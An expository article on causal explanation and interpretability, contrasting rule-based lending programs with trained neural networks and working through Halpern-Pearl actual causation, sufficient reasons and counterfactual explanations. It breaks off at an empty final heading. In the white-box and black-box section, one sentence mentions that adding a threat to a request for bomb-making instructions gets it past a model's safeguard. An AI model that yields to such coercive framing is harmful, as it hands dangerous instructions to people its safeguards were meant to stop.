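# Causal explanation and interpretability in symbolic and neural AI systems

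## Two ways to build a system that decides

Causal explanation in artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to identify what caused a particular output, such as a lender's program refusing an applicant or an image classifier rating the tissue in a mammogram as dense. Interpretability is a related research field that looks for ways to make AI systems easier for people to understand. Both depend on how engineers built the system, and there are two broad traditions. In one, people write rules and a program applies them. In the other, people write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match a set of examples, and those numbers then determine every later output. Many people believe that it is possible to explain the decisions of rule systems but not those of trained networks. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a cause and as an explanation, and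 partly on how the two kinds of system work.

### Three rules for lending

A symbolic system is a program that decides by applying explicit rules or logical inference to expressions whose parts stand, by design, for concepts. A very small one might contain three rules, written by a lender:

1. If the applicant's yearly income is at least three times the yearly repayments, then the applicant can afford the loan.
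2. If the applicant has missed no payments in the past two years, then the applicant is reliable.
3. If the applicant can afford the loan and is reliable, then approve.

Besides the rules, the program needs facts and an engine. The facts describe one applicant: income 30,000, yearly repayments 8,000, missed payments 0. The engine is a general procedure that compares the "if" part of each rule with the facts, adds the "then" part to the facts whenever the "if" part holds, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. For this applicant, rule 1 adds "can afford the loan" (30,000 is more than 24,000) and rule 2 adds "reliable". On the next round, both conditions of rule 3 are among the facts, so it adds "approve". The trace is the complete record, in order, of the steps the system executed to reach one decision.

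If the applicant had missed one payment, rule 2 would no longer apply, so rule 3's second condition would not be met and the engine would stop without deriving "approve". The program has no rule for refusing applicants. The lender has set it to refuse whenever the engine stops without deriving "approve".

The engine contains nothing about loans, so loading it with medical rules turns it into a medical program. MYCIN, a 1970s system with about 450 rules for diagnosing blood infections, was organized roughly this way. The engine only matches strings of characters, so the meaning of a word like "reliable" has to come from the lender. If "X17" replaced "reliable" throughout, the program would make exactly the same decisions, though a loan officer would find the trace much harder to read. Symbolic AI includes theorem provers, planning programs and algebra software as well as if-then rules, and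 all of these work through stored expressions in explicit steps.

### Neurons, layers and training

A sub-symbolic system decides by numerical operations on values that need not stand for concepts one by one. Nearly always it is a trained neural network, and the unit of a network is the artificial neuron. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a neuron as a function: take the weighted sum of the inputs, add a constant (the bias), and apply an activation function σ to the result. With two inputs,

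output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose x₁ is the applicant's income divided by the yearly repayments and x₂ is the number of missed payments. Let the weights be w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −1.5, and the bias b = −2. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the lender approves when this output exceeds 0.5. For the applicant with an income of 30,000 and no missed payments, x₁ is 3.75, the sum is 3 − 0 − 2 = 1, and the output is 0.73, so the lender approves. With one missed payment, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output to 0.38, so the lender refuses.

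So far the neuron gives the same decisions as the three rules. But if the income rises to 48,000 and the missed payment remains, the neuron's output is 0.79, an approval, while the rules lead to a refusal at any income. Each input raises or lowers the neuron's total by some amount, and a large change in one direction can outweigh a change in the other. No part of the neuron corresponds to a condition that an applicant either meets or fails.

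A single neuron is easy to interpret because each weight applies to a named input. A network arranges many neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called activations, are the inputs of the next. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. People chose the meaning of the network's inputs and final outputs, but nobody assigned a meaning to the activations in between.

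*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital developed to rate the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers. The first 17 are convolutional, which means they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, and the last connects every incoming value to every output. The network takes in a mammogram as a set of numbers and produces a short list of numbers, and the system assigns the image to the most probable of four categories. It matched the experts' four-way rating 77% of the time in testing and 90% in clinical use.

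Training determines the final weights. Engineers choose the training data, fix the architecture (how many neurons, in what arrangement, with which activation function) and set the weights to starting values. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the correct answer, and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, which they choose too, scales these changes. Suppose the applicant with one missed payment in fact repaid, so the correct output was 1. The neuron gave 0.38, and the squared loss is (1 − 0.38)², about 0.39. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves w₁ from 0.80 to 0.91, w₂ from −1.50 to −1.47 and b from −2.00 to −1.97. The output for the same applicant rises to 0.49. Training repeats such steps over all the training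 examples (41,479 mammograms in the breast-tissue case), and the engineers then check the network on examples they held back.

### The names, and systems that mix the two

The term "symbolic" goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who in 1976 described a "physical symbol system", which consists of physical patterns (symbols), structures that combine them (expressions), and processes that turn expressions into new ones. They proposed that such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The proposal is informative only if symbols have meanings that people can recognise and can be combined into larger symbols, as "dog" and "tail" can. If every digit in a computer's memory counts as a symbol, then every program is a symbolic system, including neural networks, and the term no longer distinguishes one kind of system from another. "Sub-symbolic"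 became common in the 1980s, largely through the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, as a term for processing at a level below such symbols.

Symbolic methods dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to about the mid-1990s. The first mathematical model of networked neurons dates from 1943, but neural networks became the leading approach only after 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat every rival program at classifying a large collection of photographs.

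Many systems in 2026 combine both traditions. A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and engineers often let it write a short computer program, which an ordinary interpreter then executes line by line. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with a theorem prover, has settled several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The labels "symbolic" and "neural" therefore fit the parts of a system better than whole products. If a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and reports "missed payments: 1", and the three lending rules do the rest, the trace of the rules shows every step after that report but doesn't show how the network arrived at the 1.

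### Explanation, understanding, interpretability, transparency

People who work on these systems often use four terms interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study of people in industry and universities, begins by noting that the field does not clearly distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability". Most interviewees wanted common definitions.

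An explanation is an answer to a why-question, a definition that Miller (2018) adopts from philosophy in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. For example, "Because of the missed payment" answers the question "Why did the program refuse this applicant?" Writers disagree about whether the person who asked must be able to understand the answer. Miller holds that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is not enough, because explaining transfers knowledge from one person or agent to another, and most lay users could not understand the chain. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an account that correctly connects the output to what produced it is an explanation, even if it is a bad one that nobody can follow. The disagreement hardly arises with a three-rule program, since anyone can follow the chain.

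Understanding, by contrast, is a state of a person, so an engineer may understand a network's output that a radiologist does not. Erasmus and colleagues argue that understanding something requires being able to explain it, but that people can explain things they do not yet understand, as students regularly do while learning. It is harder to tell whether another person has understood. Demichelis (2026) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that the only evidence is the person's own sense of having understood. That seems too strong, because one could also test the loan officer's understanding by asking for a prediction of what the program will do with the next applicant.

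Interpretability is how readily a system yields explanations people understand. It comes in degrees and depends on the observer, and *GFGE* (2026) includes both features in its definition. The term also has other uses. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing, while *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes explainability, or explanation for ordinary people, from interpretability in a narrower sense, or explanation for theorists.

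The remaining term, transparency, means access to a system's workings. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) uses it in nearly this sense, tying transparency to the availability of information about a model's training and structure. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sets a more demanding standard, that we understand the mechanism. He asks whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each part has an intuitive meaning, and whether we understand the training procedure. These are useful questions, but they belong under interpretability. If transparency already includes understanding, we have no word for the access of someone who has all the code and weights but still cannot say why the system produced its output.

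### White boxes and black boxes

Engineers call a device a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not what happens between them, and a white box when they can see inside. In AI, "black box" has come to cover two different conditions. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished in 2019 between models that are too complex for anyone to understand and models that are opaque only to outsiders because a company keeps them secret. A program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending is secret, though its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex, so it lacks transparency but might be quite interpretable. A large network with published weights is transparent but too complex to interpret easily.

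The labels also apply to methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls a method black-box if it uses only a network's behaviour, and white-box if it draws on the internal mechanisms. A black-box tester may discover that adding a threat to a request for bomb-making instructions gets the request past a model's safeguard. The tester knows that the safeguard failed, but not which components were responsible. Researchers can study the same network with both kinds of method, so the existence of black-box methods does not show that anything about the network is impossible to inspect.

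Rule systems are commonly described as white boxes and neural networks as black boxes. Demichelis writes that the problem of explainability hardly arose while symbolic AI dominated, because programs operated on symbols that meant something to us, such as "red", "dog" or "big". He contrasts this with neural networks, where each calculation may be very simple, but the calculations are so interconnected that the numbers gradually lose their reference, and nobody can know what the value 0.42 means at neuron 456. Some go further and argue that only symbolic systems can be explained at all. Lipton rejects the claim that rule systems are white boxes, because a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network.

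Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect every step of its calculation, which makes it puzzling to call the network a black box. The 0.42 at neuron 456 is the activation function applied to a sum of weights multiplied by values from the previous layer, and a programmer can print every term. The programmer can also rerun the calculation with the same software, hardware and random seed and get the same output. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that networks are already explainable. The breast-tissue network's rating of a given mammogram can be deduced from its weights, connections and input values, together with the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. With more layers, the rating can still be deduced, though the deduction is longer and harder to understand.

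Stein and Raidl point out that a network's designers may not understand how it learned, even though they have full access to the learning process. They attribute part of the difficulty to the dynamics of training, in which small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different results.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a test of how much a reader can learn from a neural network's weights alone. OpenAI's language model Astra received about 17,000 weights from small networks for simple video games, with no tools and no way to run the networks. It reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed mechanics such as which action whacks a mole or what makes the hazards fire. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked out the mole game's three-by-three grid in 3 of 10 runs and never described a network accurately. The weights contained all of this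 information, but neither model recovered most of what an auditor would want to know. Because the networks were tiny and the readers were language models, the result is only weak evidence of what a patient engineer with a debugger could find.

A loan officer might have the short trace of a program's decision to refuse a loan, while a radiologist has a printout of every multiplication behind a neural network's rating of one mammogram. Both have complete access to the calculation and could repeat it to get the same answer. Most people would say that the loan officer knows why the program refused the loan, but that the radiologist does not know why the network rated the tissue as dense. The printout is much longer than the trace, its intermediate numbers have no names, and nobody chose the network's weights. It is not obvious which of these differences matters for explanation, or whether any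 of them is more than a matter of degree.

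## What it is for something to cause a decision

A person can have a complete record of a calculation without knowing what caused its result. The trace of a loan decision includes every rule the engine applied, even if the decision would have been the same without some of them, and the printout for a mammogram includes every multiplication. Identifying the causes requires asking what would have happened if something in the record had been different.

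### Interventions and the but-for test

Most work on causal explanation in AI starts from interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism to run. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A barometer's reading rises and falls with the air pressure, but pushing the reading up has no effect on the pressure. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use this example to show how interventions give causation a direction, in this case from the pressure to the reading.

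The philosopher James Woodward built an influential theory of explanation on this idea in 2003. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022), where XAI means explainable AI, quotes Woodward's requirement that an explanation answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". The explanation should let someone work out how the outcome would have changed if the factors it mentions had been different. This approach suits software unusually well. Researchers can't rerun a smoker's life without the cigarettes, but an engineer can set one variable in a program, run it again on the same input and see whether the output changes.

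Philosophers distinguish general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causation, which are about what caused a particular event. For example, a regulator might ask whether missed payments generally lead a lender to refuse people, while an applicant wants to know what caused the lender to refuse her.

The obvious test for an actual cause is the but-for test that courts use: would the outcome have happened without this event? It often works, but Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, repeats a well-known case in which it fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Almost everybody thinks Suzy's throw was a cause, but it fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it.

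### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 paper simplifies it. All the versions need a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Factors outside the model, called the context, fix the starting values. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

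Let M be the model and u the context. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1. X = x and φ both actually hold.
- AC2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and a different setting x′ of X, such that φ fails when X is x′ and W keeps the values w that it actually had. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
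- AC3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 restricts causes to things that happened. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing. AC2 is the main condition. When W is empty, it is the but-for test, and otherwise it is the but-for test with some other facts held fixed as they actually were.

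Applying this to the bottle requires variables for whether each child throws and whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not in fact hit. If we hold that fact fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whichever other facts we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed W to take values that it never had, which led to some odd results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Under the older versions, the antidote is a cause of the survival because it would have made a difference if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified version, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove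 that his definition is right, and he defends it by how it classifies cases like these.

### Two lenders who always agree

The definition matters for AI because the same decisions can have different causes in different systems. Suppose two lenders record whether each applicant has no guarantor (N), has existing debt (D) and has missed a payment (M). Each variable is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

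Lender A applies two rules in order, and approves anyone whom neither rule refuses:

1. If the applicant has debt and no guarantor, refuse.
2. If rule 1 did not fire, and the applicant has missed a payment and has no guarantor, refuse.

Lender B uses a single neuron, which refuses when 2N + D + M is at least 3.

The lenders make the same decision for all eight possible combinations of facts, so nobody could tell them apart by comparing inputs with outputs. If the applicant has a guarantor, neither of A's rules can fire, and B's total is at most 2. If she has no guarantor, either debt or a missed payment is enough for both lenders to refuse her.

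Now take an applicant with debt, a missed payment and no guarantor. Both lenders refuse her. The equations for Lender A, where R₁ and R₂ stand for the firing of the two rules, are:

- R₁ = D and N
- R₂ = M and N and not R₁
- Refuse = R₁ or R₂

For this applicant R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0, because rule 1 fires and the program never gets to rule 2.

The missing guarantor is a but-for cause of the refusal at both lenders. If N were 0, neither rule would fire at Lender A, the total at Lender B would drop from 4 to 2, and both lenders would approve.

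The debt fails the but-for test at Lender A. With D at 0, rule 1 does not fire, so the program goes on to rule 2, which fires, and the lender still refuses her. But AC2 permits holding R₂ at its actual value of 0, and with D also at 0, Lender A approves. So the debt, by itself, is an actual cause of the refusal. It corresponds to Suzy's throw, and rule 2 corresponds to Billy's rock, which would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not shattered it first.

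The missed payment is not a cause at Lender A. Rule 1 still fires when M is set to 0, and holding other variables at their actual values would not prevent the refusal. The missed payment cannot be part of a larger cause either, because debt and the missing guarantor are each causes on their own, and adding the missed payment to either would violate AC3.

At Lender B, changing only the debt or only the missed payment lowers the total from 4 to 3, and the neuron still outputs a refusal. Holding other variables at their actual values does not change this output, since those values keep the total at 3 or more. Changing both facts lowers the total to 2, and the neuron outputs an approval. So the debt and the missed payment together are the cause, and neither is a cause alone.

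An accurate letter from Lender A would therefore mention the debt and the missing guarantor. It would leave out the missed payment, even though it is on file and would have been enough for a refusal if she had had no debt.

Under other definitions, the debt and the missed payment are each a cause at Lender B. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, follow a convention that any part of a cause is itself a cause, which gives this result. So do the 2005 version and a separate definition that Beckers proposes. The two lenders still differ, because on all of these accounts the missed payment is a cause at Lender B but not at Lender A.

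The difference arises because Lender A has a step that blocks another step, and engineers can build such steps out of either rules or neurons. Three neurons could do Lender A's work: one that fires when N + D is at least 2, one that fires when N + M − R₁ is at least 2, and one that outputs a refusal when either of the first two fires. The causes would be the same as with the two rules.

### Sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations

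Much of the research on explaining AI decisions looks for something other than actual causes, such as sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. For the applicant with all three facts, there are two sufficient reasons: no guarantor and debt, or no guarantor and a missed payment. Researchers compute sufficient reasons for both decision trees and networks. But according to Kelly and Chockler, the standard methods are efficient only for linear or monotonic models (a monotonic model's output never falls when an input rises), and image classifiers are neither.

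For images, researchers therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee, a minimal set of pixels that produces the label when a fixed value masks all the others. Kelly and Chockler show that uncovering more pixels can change the label. Given only a small patch of one ladybug photograph, a network answered "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels, the answer changed to a young newt, and with the whole photograph visible it was "ladybug" again.

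A counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced the idea to this field in 2017. The applicant could have got the loan by finding a guarantor, or by having neither the debt nor the missed payment.

| For the applicant with all three facts | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual causes among the inputs | no guarantor; debt | no guarantor; debt and missed payment together |
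| Sufficient reasons | no guarantor and debt; no guarantor and missed payment | the same |
| Minimal changes that lead to approval | a guarantor; no debt and no missed payment | the same |

Sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations of this kind depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so they are the same for two lenders who always agree. Actual causes also depend on how the system got from the input to the output.

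*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) combines the two ideas. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome in every situation under consideration, where at least one of those facts is part of an actual cause. If somebody already knows that the applicant has no guarantor, debt explains the refusal at Lender A. A missed payment would also guarantee a refusal, but it is not an explanation here because it is not part of any cause when the applicant also has debt.

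Beckers places actual causes, on his definition, between the other two notions: every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause, and every actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation. He also shows that sufficient and counterfactual explanations each come in several versions when the inputs affect one another. In his example, a lender approves applicants whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000, and savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 reaches only 200,000, so the lender refuses. With the same savings, she would have needed an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income would also have raised her savings, so just over 85,000 would have been enough. Although 100,000 is correct about the lender's formula, 85,000 is better advice, provided that she does not spend the extra savings.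 Beckers concludes that an explanation should state which facts it holds fixed and which facts nobody may interfere with.

The same example shows why a reliable sign of approval may be useless as advice. Customers with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan, but renting a box does not help anyone get a loan. Beckers proves that if no input affects any other, the different versions of sufficiency become equivalent, and so do the different versions of counterfactual dependence. Many explanation methods make this assumption, although it rarely holds.

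So a question about a decision may call for a causal model of the program, of the applicant's circumstances, or of both. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers still disagree about explanation methods largely because they neglect to look for the causal model that would settle the matter. For instance, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world, and inspecting a network's weights will not answer it. That seems right, but his proof that the true causal model is enough to answer every such question is less informative than it sounds, because he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model.

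### Do causes depend on the choice of variables?

The two lenders' decisions have different causes only if the model of Lender A includes the firing of its rules. Without R₁ and R₂, the same equation describes both lenders: refuse if N and (D or M). Only the facts about the applicant can then be held fixed, and changing the debt while the missed payment stays at 1 still leads to a refusal. The debt is therefore a cause only together with the missed payment.

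Actual causes therefore depend partly on how someone chooses to model the system, and the people who developed the definition largely accept this. Halpern and Pearl write in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that the choice of a model is ultimately subjective. Halpern proves in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) that repeatedly adding variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if every addition preserves the relations among the existing variables. The choice of model can also change the verdict for ordinary software. A program with the single rule "if no guarantor, and debt or a missed payment, then refuse" looks like Lender B. But many programming languages evaluate "debt or a missed payment" by checking the debt first and skipping the other check if there is debt, and a model that includes those checks looks like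 Lender A.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that only the choice of variables is subjective. Once someone has chosen them, the world determines which equations are true, and others can test those equations by intervening. They compare the modeller to a lawyer who blames a crash on faulty brakes and has to justify that description in court. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road and a sociologist might blame the pub nearby, and in their view all these answers can be reasonable.

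Decision systems allow a better reply, because engineers can access their parts. Lender A's program either executes rule 2 or does not, and an engineer can disable the rule. No part of Lender B's neuron computes "debt only", "missed payment only" or "both". Adding variables for these could make Lender B look the same as Lender A, but an engineer would have nothing to hold fixed. Halpern adds such variables to a model of a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and a dropped match, which makes each a cause in its own right. The neuron does compute partial sums, such as 2N + D, but holding one at its actual value can only keep the total up, so the debt alone never becomes a cause, whatever the order of addition.

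This reply is open to challenge because the verdict that the debt caused the refusal at Lender A relies on a situation in which rule 2 malfunctions, failing to fire although all its conditions hold. People tend to blame unusual events rather than routine ones, and to match this tendency Halpern and Hitchcock consider only situations that are at least as normal as what actually happened. The restriction also ends the infinite switching. Halpern shows that, under suitable assumptions about what is normal, added variables can turn a cause into a non-cause but not the reverse. If a malfunctioning rule counts as abnormal, the debt alone is no longer a cause at Lender A, the pair becomes the cause, and the lenders are alike again. Someone who has to assign blame might have more reason to accept the restriction than an auditor, who has little, since disabling a rule to see what it was doing is a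 routine way to test a program.

### Computing the causes of a network's outputs

With only three facts, a person can find the actual causes by hand. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) automates the search for trained networks, using the modified definition. Someone must first supply a causal model of the inputs in which every variable is a yes-or-no fact.

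Their algorithm goes through possible causes from smallest to largest and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which ensures that AC3 is satisfied. For each remaining set, it reverses the facts in the set. Every other variable can then either stay at its actual value or follow its equation. Trying every combination of these choices would take too long, so the algorithm leaves them open and calculates a lower and an upper bound on the network's output across all the combinations. If the decision matches the original throughout that range, the algorithm discards all of those combinations. If the decision differs from the original throughout the range, the set is a cause. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes one of the open choices, tries both options, and recalculates the bounds for each. Strobel and colleagues prove that this procedure returns every minimal cause and nothing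 else.

In their worked example, a network estimates an applicant's risk of default at 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure (debt with nothing to back it). Reversing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so they are a cause. Reversing the negative cashflow alone does not bring the risk below the limit, because in the model of the applicant's finances this change also switches on the unsecured exposure. If the unsecured exposure stays off, as it actually was, the risk falls below 0.5, so the negative cashflow is also a cause.

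The method works only for small numbers of inputs. Each variable can be reversed, frozen or free, so the number of combinations grows roughly as 3ⁿ and reaches about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables. With a limit of three minutes per case, the algorithm finished every test with up to 28 variables, two thirds of those with 30, and none with 34. Trying every combination worked only up to 20 variables. The size of the network mattered much less. With ten input variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons hardly changed the running time. Still, a mammogram has far more than 28 pixels, and each pixel can take more than two values.

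These tests used artificial data, with randomly generated causal models and networks trained on them. Of the 115 cases the algorithm completed, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one, and 18.3% had none, because no permitted change would have moved the output far enough to count as different. It is hard to say how common multiple causes are in real systems, but a lender who reports "the" cause of a refusal may well be leaving out others.

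Strobel and colleagues also tried the method on food assistance. They trained a network on records from the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program to flag households whose cases probably contain an error, and they took the causal model from the federal regulations. The causal model has 20 facts, ten of which follow from the other ten. For example, a household passes the asset test if its assets are below the limit that applies to it. The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, with a median of 23 causes each. When the researchers treated the 20 facts as independent, the median rose to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious, meaning that the change no longer reversed the flag once the dependent facts had adjusted. Such a "cause" might put a household's assets above the limit and still count it as passing the asset test.

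The researchers regard the 14.9% as specific to this network and this simplified version of the regulations. In the artificial tests, the corresponding figure was only 5.0%. The network was also a poor predictor, correct for 62.8% of households when always giving the more common answer would have been correct for 60.3%. The factors that cause the network to flag a household are therefore not a good guide to what leads to errors in real cases.

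The method accounts for how the applicant's circumstances affect one another, but it treats the network as a single equation from inputs to output, so it would return the same causes for Lender A and Lender B. Telling them apart requires intervening on a system's internal parts.

### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Kelly and Chockler, following Miller, describe a contrastive explanation as an answer to the question "why did this happen, and not that?" The alternative is obvious when the only outcomes are approval and refusal, but when there are more, the answer can depend on which alternative the person means.

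Suppose that Lender B refuses when the total is 3 or more, offers a loan at a higher rate when it is exactly 2, and offers the standard rate when it is below 2. The applicant with all three facts got a refusal rather than the higher rate because she has no guarantor, or because she has both debt and a missed payment. Changing the first fact or the other two together would bring her total from 4 to 2. She got a refusal rather than the standard rate because she has no guarantor and has debt, or because she has no guarantor and has missed a payment. A guarantor alone would not be enough, since the total would have to fall to 1. The breast-tissue network has four categories, so "Why did it rate this tissue as dense?" is three questions, one for each of the other categories.

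Whether something counts as a cause also depends on what it is contrasted with. In Beckers's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 75,000. Having that income rather than 86,000 explains the refusal, but having it rather than 80,000 does not, because the lender would have refused at 80,000 as well.

### Triggering and structuring causes

All of these explanations take the lender's rules or weights as given. An applicant might also want to know why this lender counts debt against people at all. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets a process off, and a structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has that effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ringing, while the electrician's work is the reason the button rings a bell instead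 of turning on a light.

In a decision system, the input is the triggering cause, and the programming or training is the structuring cause. At Lender A, somebody wrote the two rules and put the debt rule first. If the missed-payments rule had come first, every applicant would get the same decision. But for the applicant with all three facts, the missed payment rather than the debt would be a cause of the refusal.

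Training can play the same role. After one training step on the applicant who had missed a payment but in fact repaid, the lending neuron's output for that applicant was still just below the approval threshold. A second step raises it to 0.59, above the threshold, so the next applicant with the same figures will get a loan. Her income is a triggering cause of the approval, and the earlier borrower's repayment is a structuring cause. Engineers could check this by removing the earlier borrower from the training data and retraining the neuron, which would then still refuse her.

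The structuring causes of the breast-tissue network's ratings are much harder to find. Leaving out a single training image would probably not change the rating of a given mammogram, so the minimal causes among the images are likely to be large groups, and there may be very many of them. Engineers would have to retrain the network for each group they tested, using the same starting weights every time because those also affect the result.

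The two kinds of structuring cause also differ in how they can be explained. The person who wrote a lending rule can usually give a reason for it, perhaps that past borrowers with other debts often failed to repay. For a single weight in a trained network, we can point only to the data, the loss function and the learning algorithm, none of which the engineers chose with that weight in mind.

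## Understanding a process by being able to rebuild it

On the rebuilding account, to understand a process is to be able to reproduce it from its components. Rule systems seem to do well by this standard because people assemble them piece by piece and write each rule for a reason, while networks seem to do badly because nobody chose their weights. But there are several different ways to reproduce a process, and some of them require no understanding.

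### Knowing what we have made

The idea is much older than computers. In 1656 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued, in the dedication to his *Six Lessons to the Professors of the Mathematics*, that we can demonstrate truths only about things we construct ourselves. He included geometry, because we draw the figures, and political philosophy, because we make the state. We did not make natural bodies, so we can only reason back from their effects to what their causes may be.

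The best-known version of this idea comes from the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico, who wrote in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable. He thought that only God fully understands nature, because God made it, but that people can understand what they make themselves, such as mathematics and, as he later argued in his *New Science*, their own laws and customs.

Scientists today are more likely to quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who had "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on his blackboard when he died. Caltech Archives has a photograph of the board, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988). A short McGill Library post about the board, *Know how to solve every problem that has been solved*, takes its title from another line on it. Together, the two lines suggest that by "create" Feynman meant working out a result for himself from the beginning,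 which a physicist can do for starlight without making a star.

In *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024) apply the idea to AI. They write that understanding an object means reproducing it, in the imagination or in a computer, from its "elemental base", taking account of every local connection between the components. They conclude that only symbolic AI allows this, because each of its symbols stands for a specific concept and people can follow its steps from cause to effect.

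Hobbes would probably have classed a trained network with natural bodies, because engineers make the training program but the program sets the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks are grown, not built. They regard mechanistic interpretability, the search for causal explanations inside networks, as a peculiar natural science. The networks are man-made and mathematically exact, yet researchers have to study them by observation, conjecture and experiment.

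### Four ways to reproduce a process

The easiest way to reproduce a decision process is to copy the file and run it again. A clerk could copy the weights of the breast-tissue network to another computer as easily as the three lending rules and their engine. Both copies would give the same outputs as the originals.

Another way to rebuild a system is to repeat the procedure that produced it. Engineers can retrain a network with the same data and settings. If they also keep the starting weights and the order of the examples, they should get the same network. Otherwise, they might get one that is about as accurate but has very different weights. Hand-written rules have no training to repeat, so the closest equivalent is to ask the lender's staff to draft them again from the same policy. The staff might put the missed-payments rule before the debt rule, which at Lender A would change the causes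 of some decisions without changing any of the decisions.

A person can also step through the process in her head or on paper, an ability that Lipton calls simulatability. The three lending rules take a few seconds. The lending neuron is hardly more difficult, because its output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weighted sum plus the bias exceeds zero, so she only needs to do two multiplications and a little addition. Size matters more here than the type of system. A network with 100,000 weights is small by modern standards, but even if it used each weight only once, a person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about 28 hours. Convolutional layers would take far longer because they use each weight at many positions in the image.

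The most demanding way to rebuild a process is to construct it, without training, from parts whose roles one knows. The lender did this with the three rules. It is also possible with small networks. Lender B's neuron refuses when 2N + D + M is at least 3, and anyone can explain those numbers. The missing guarantor counts double so that debt and a missed payment cannot reach 3 on their own. The breast-tissue network had to be trained instead.

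Whichever method someone uses, the reproduction may match the original's outputs but not its workings. Lender B makes the same decisions as Lender A, but a person who studied B to understand A would wrongly conclude that a missed payment helps cause a refusal when the applicant also has debt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the network's activations at each layer. The rebuilding account needs explanatory faithfulness because it is about understanding a process, not just its results.

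### Working copies that explain nothing

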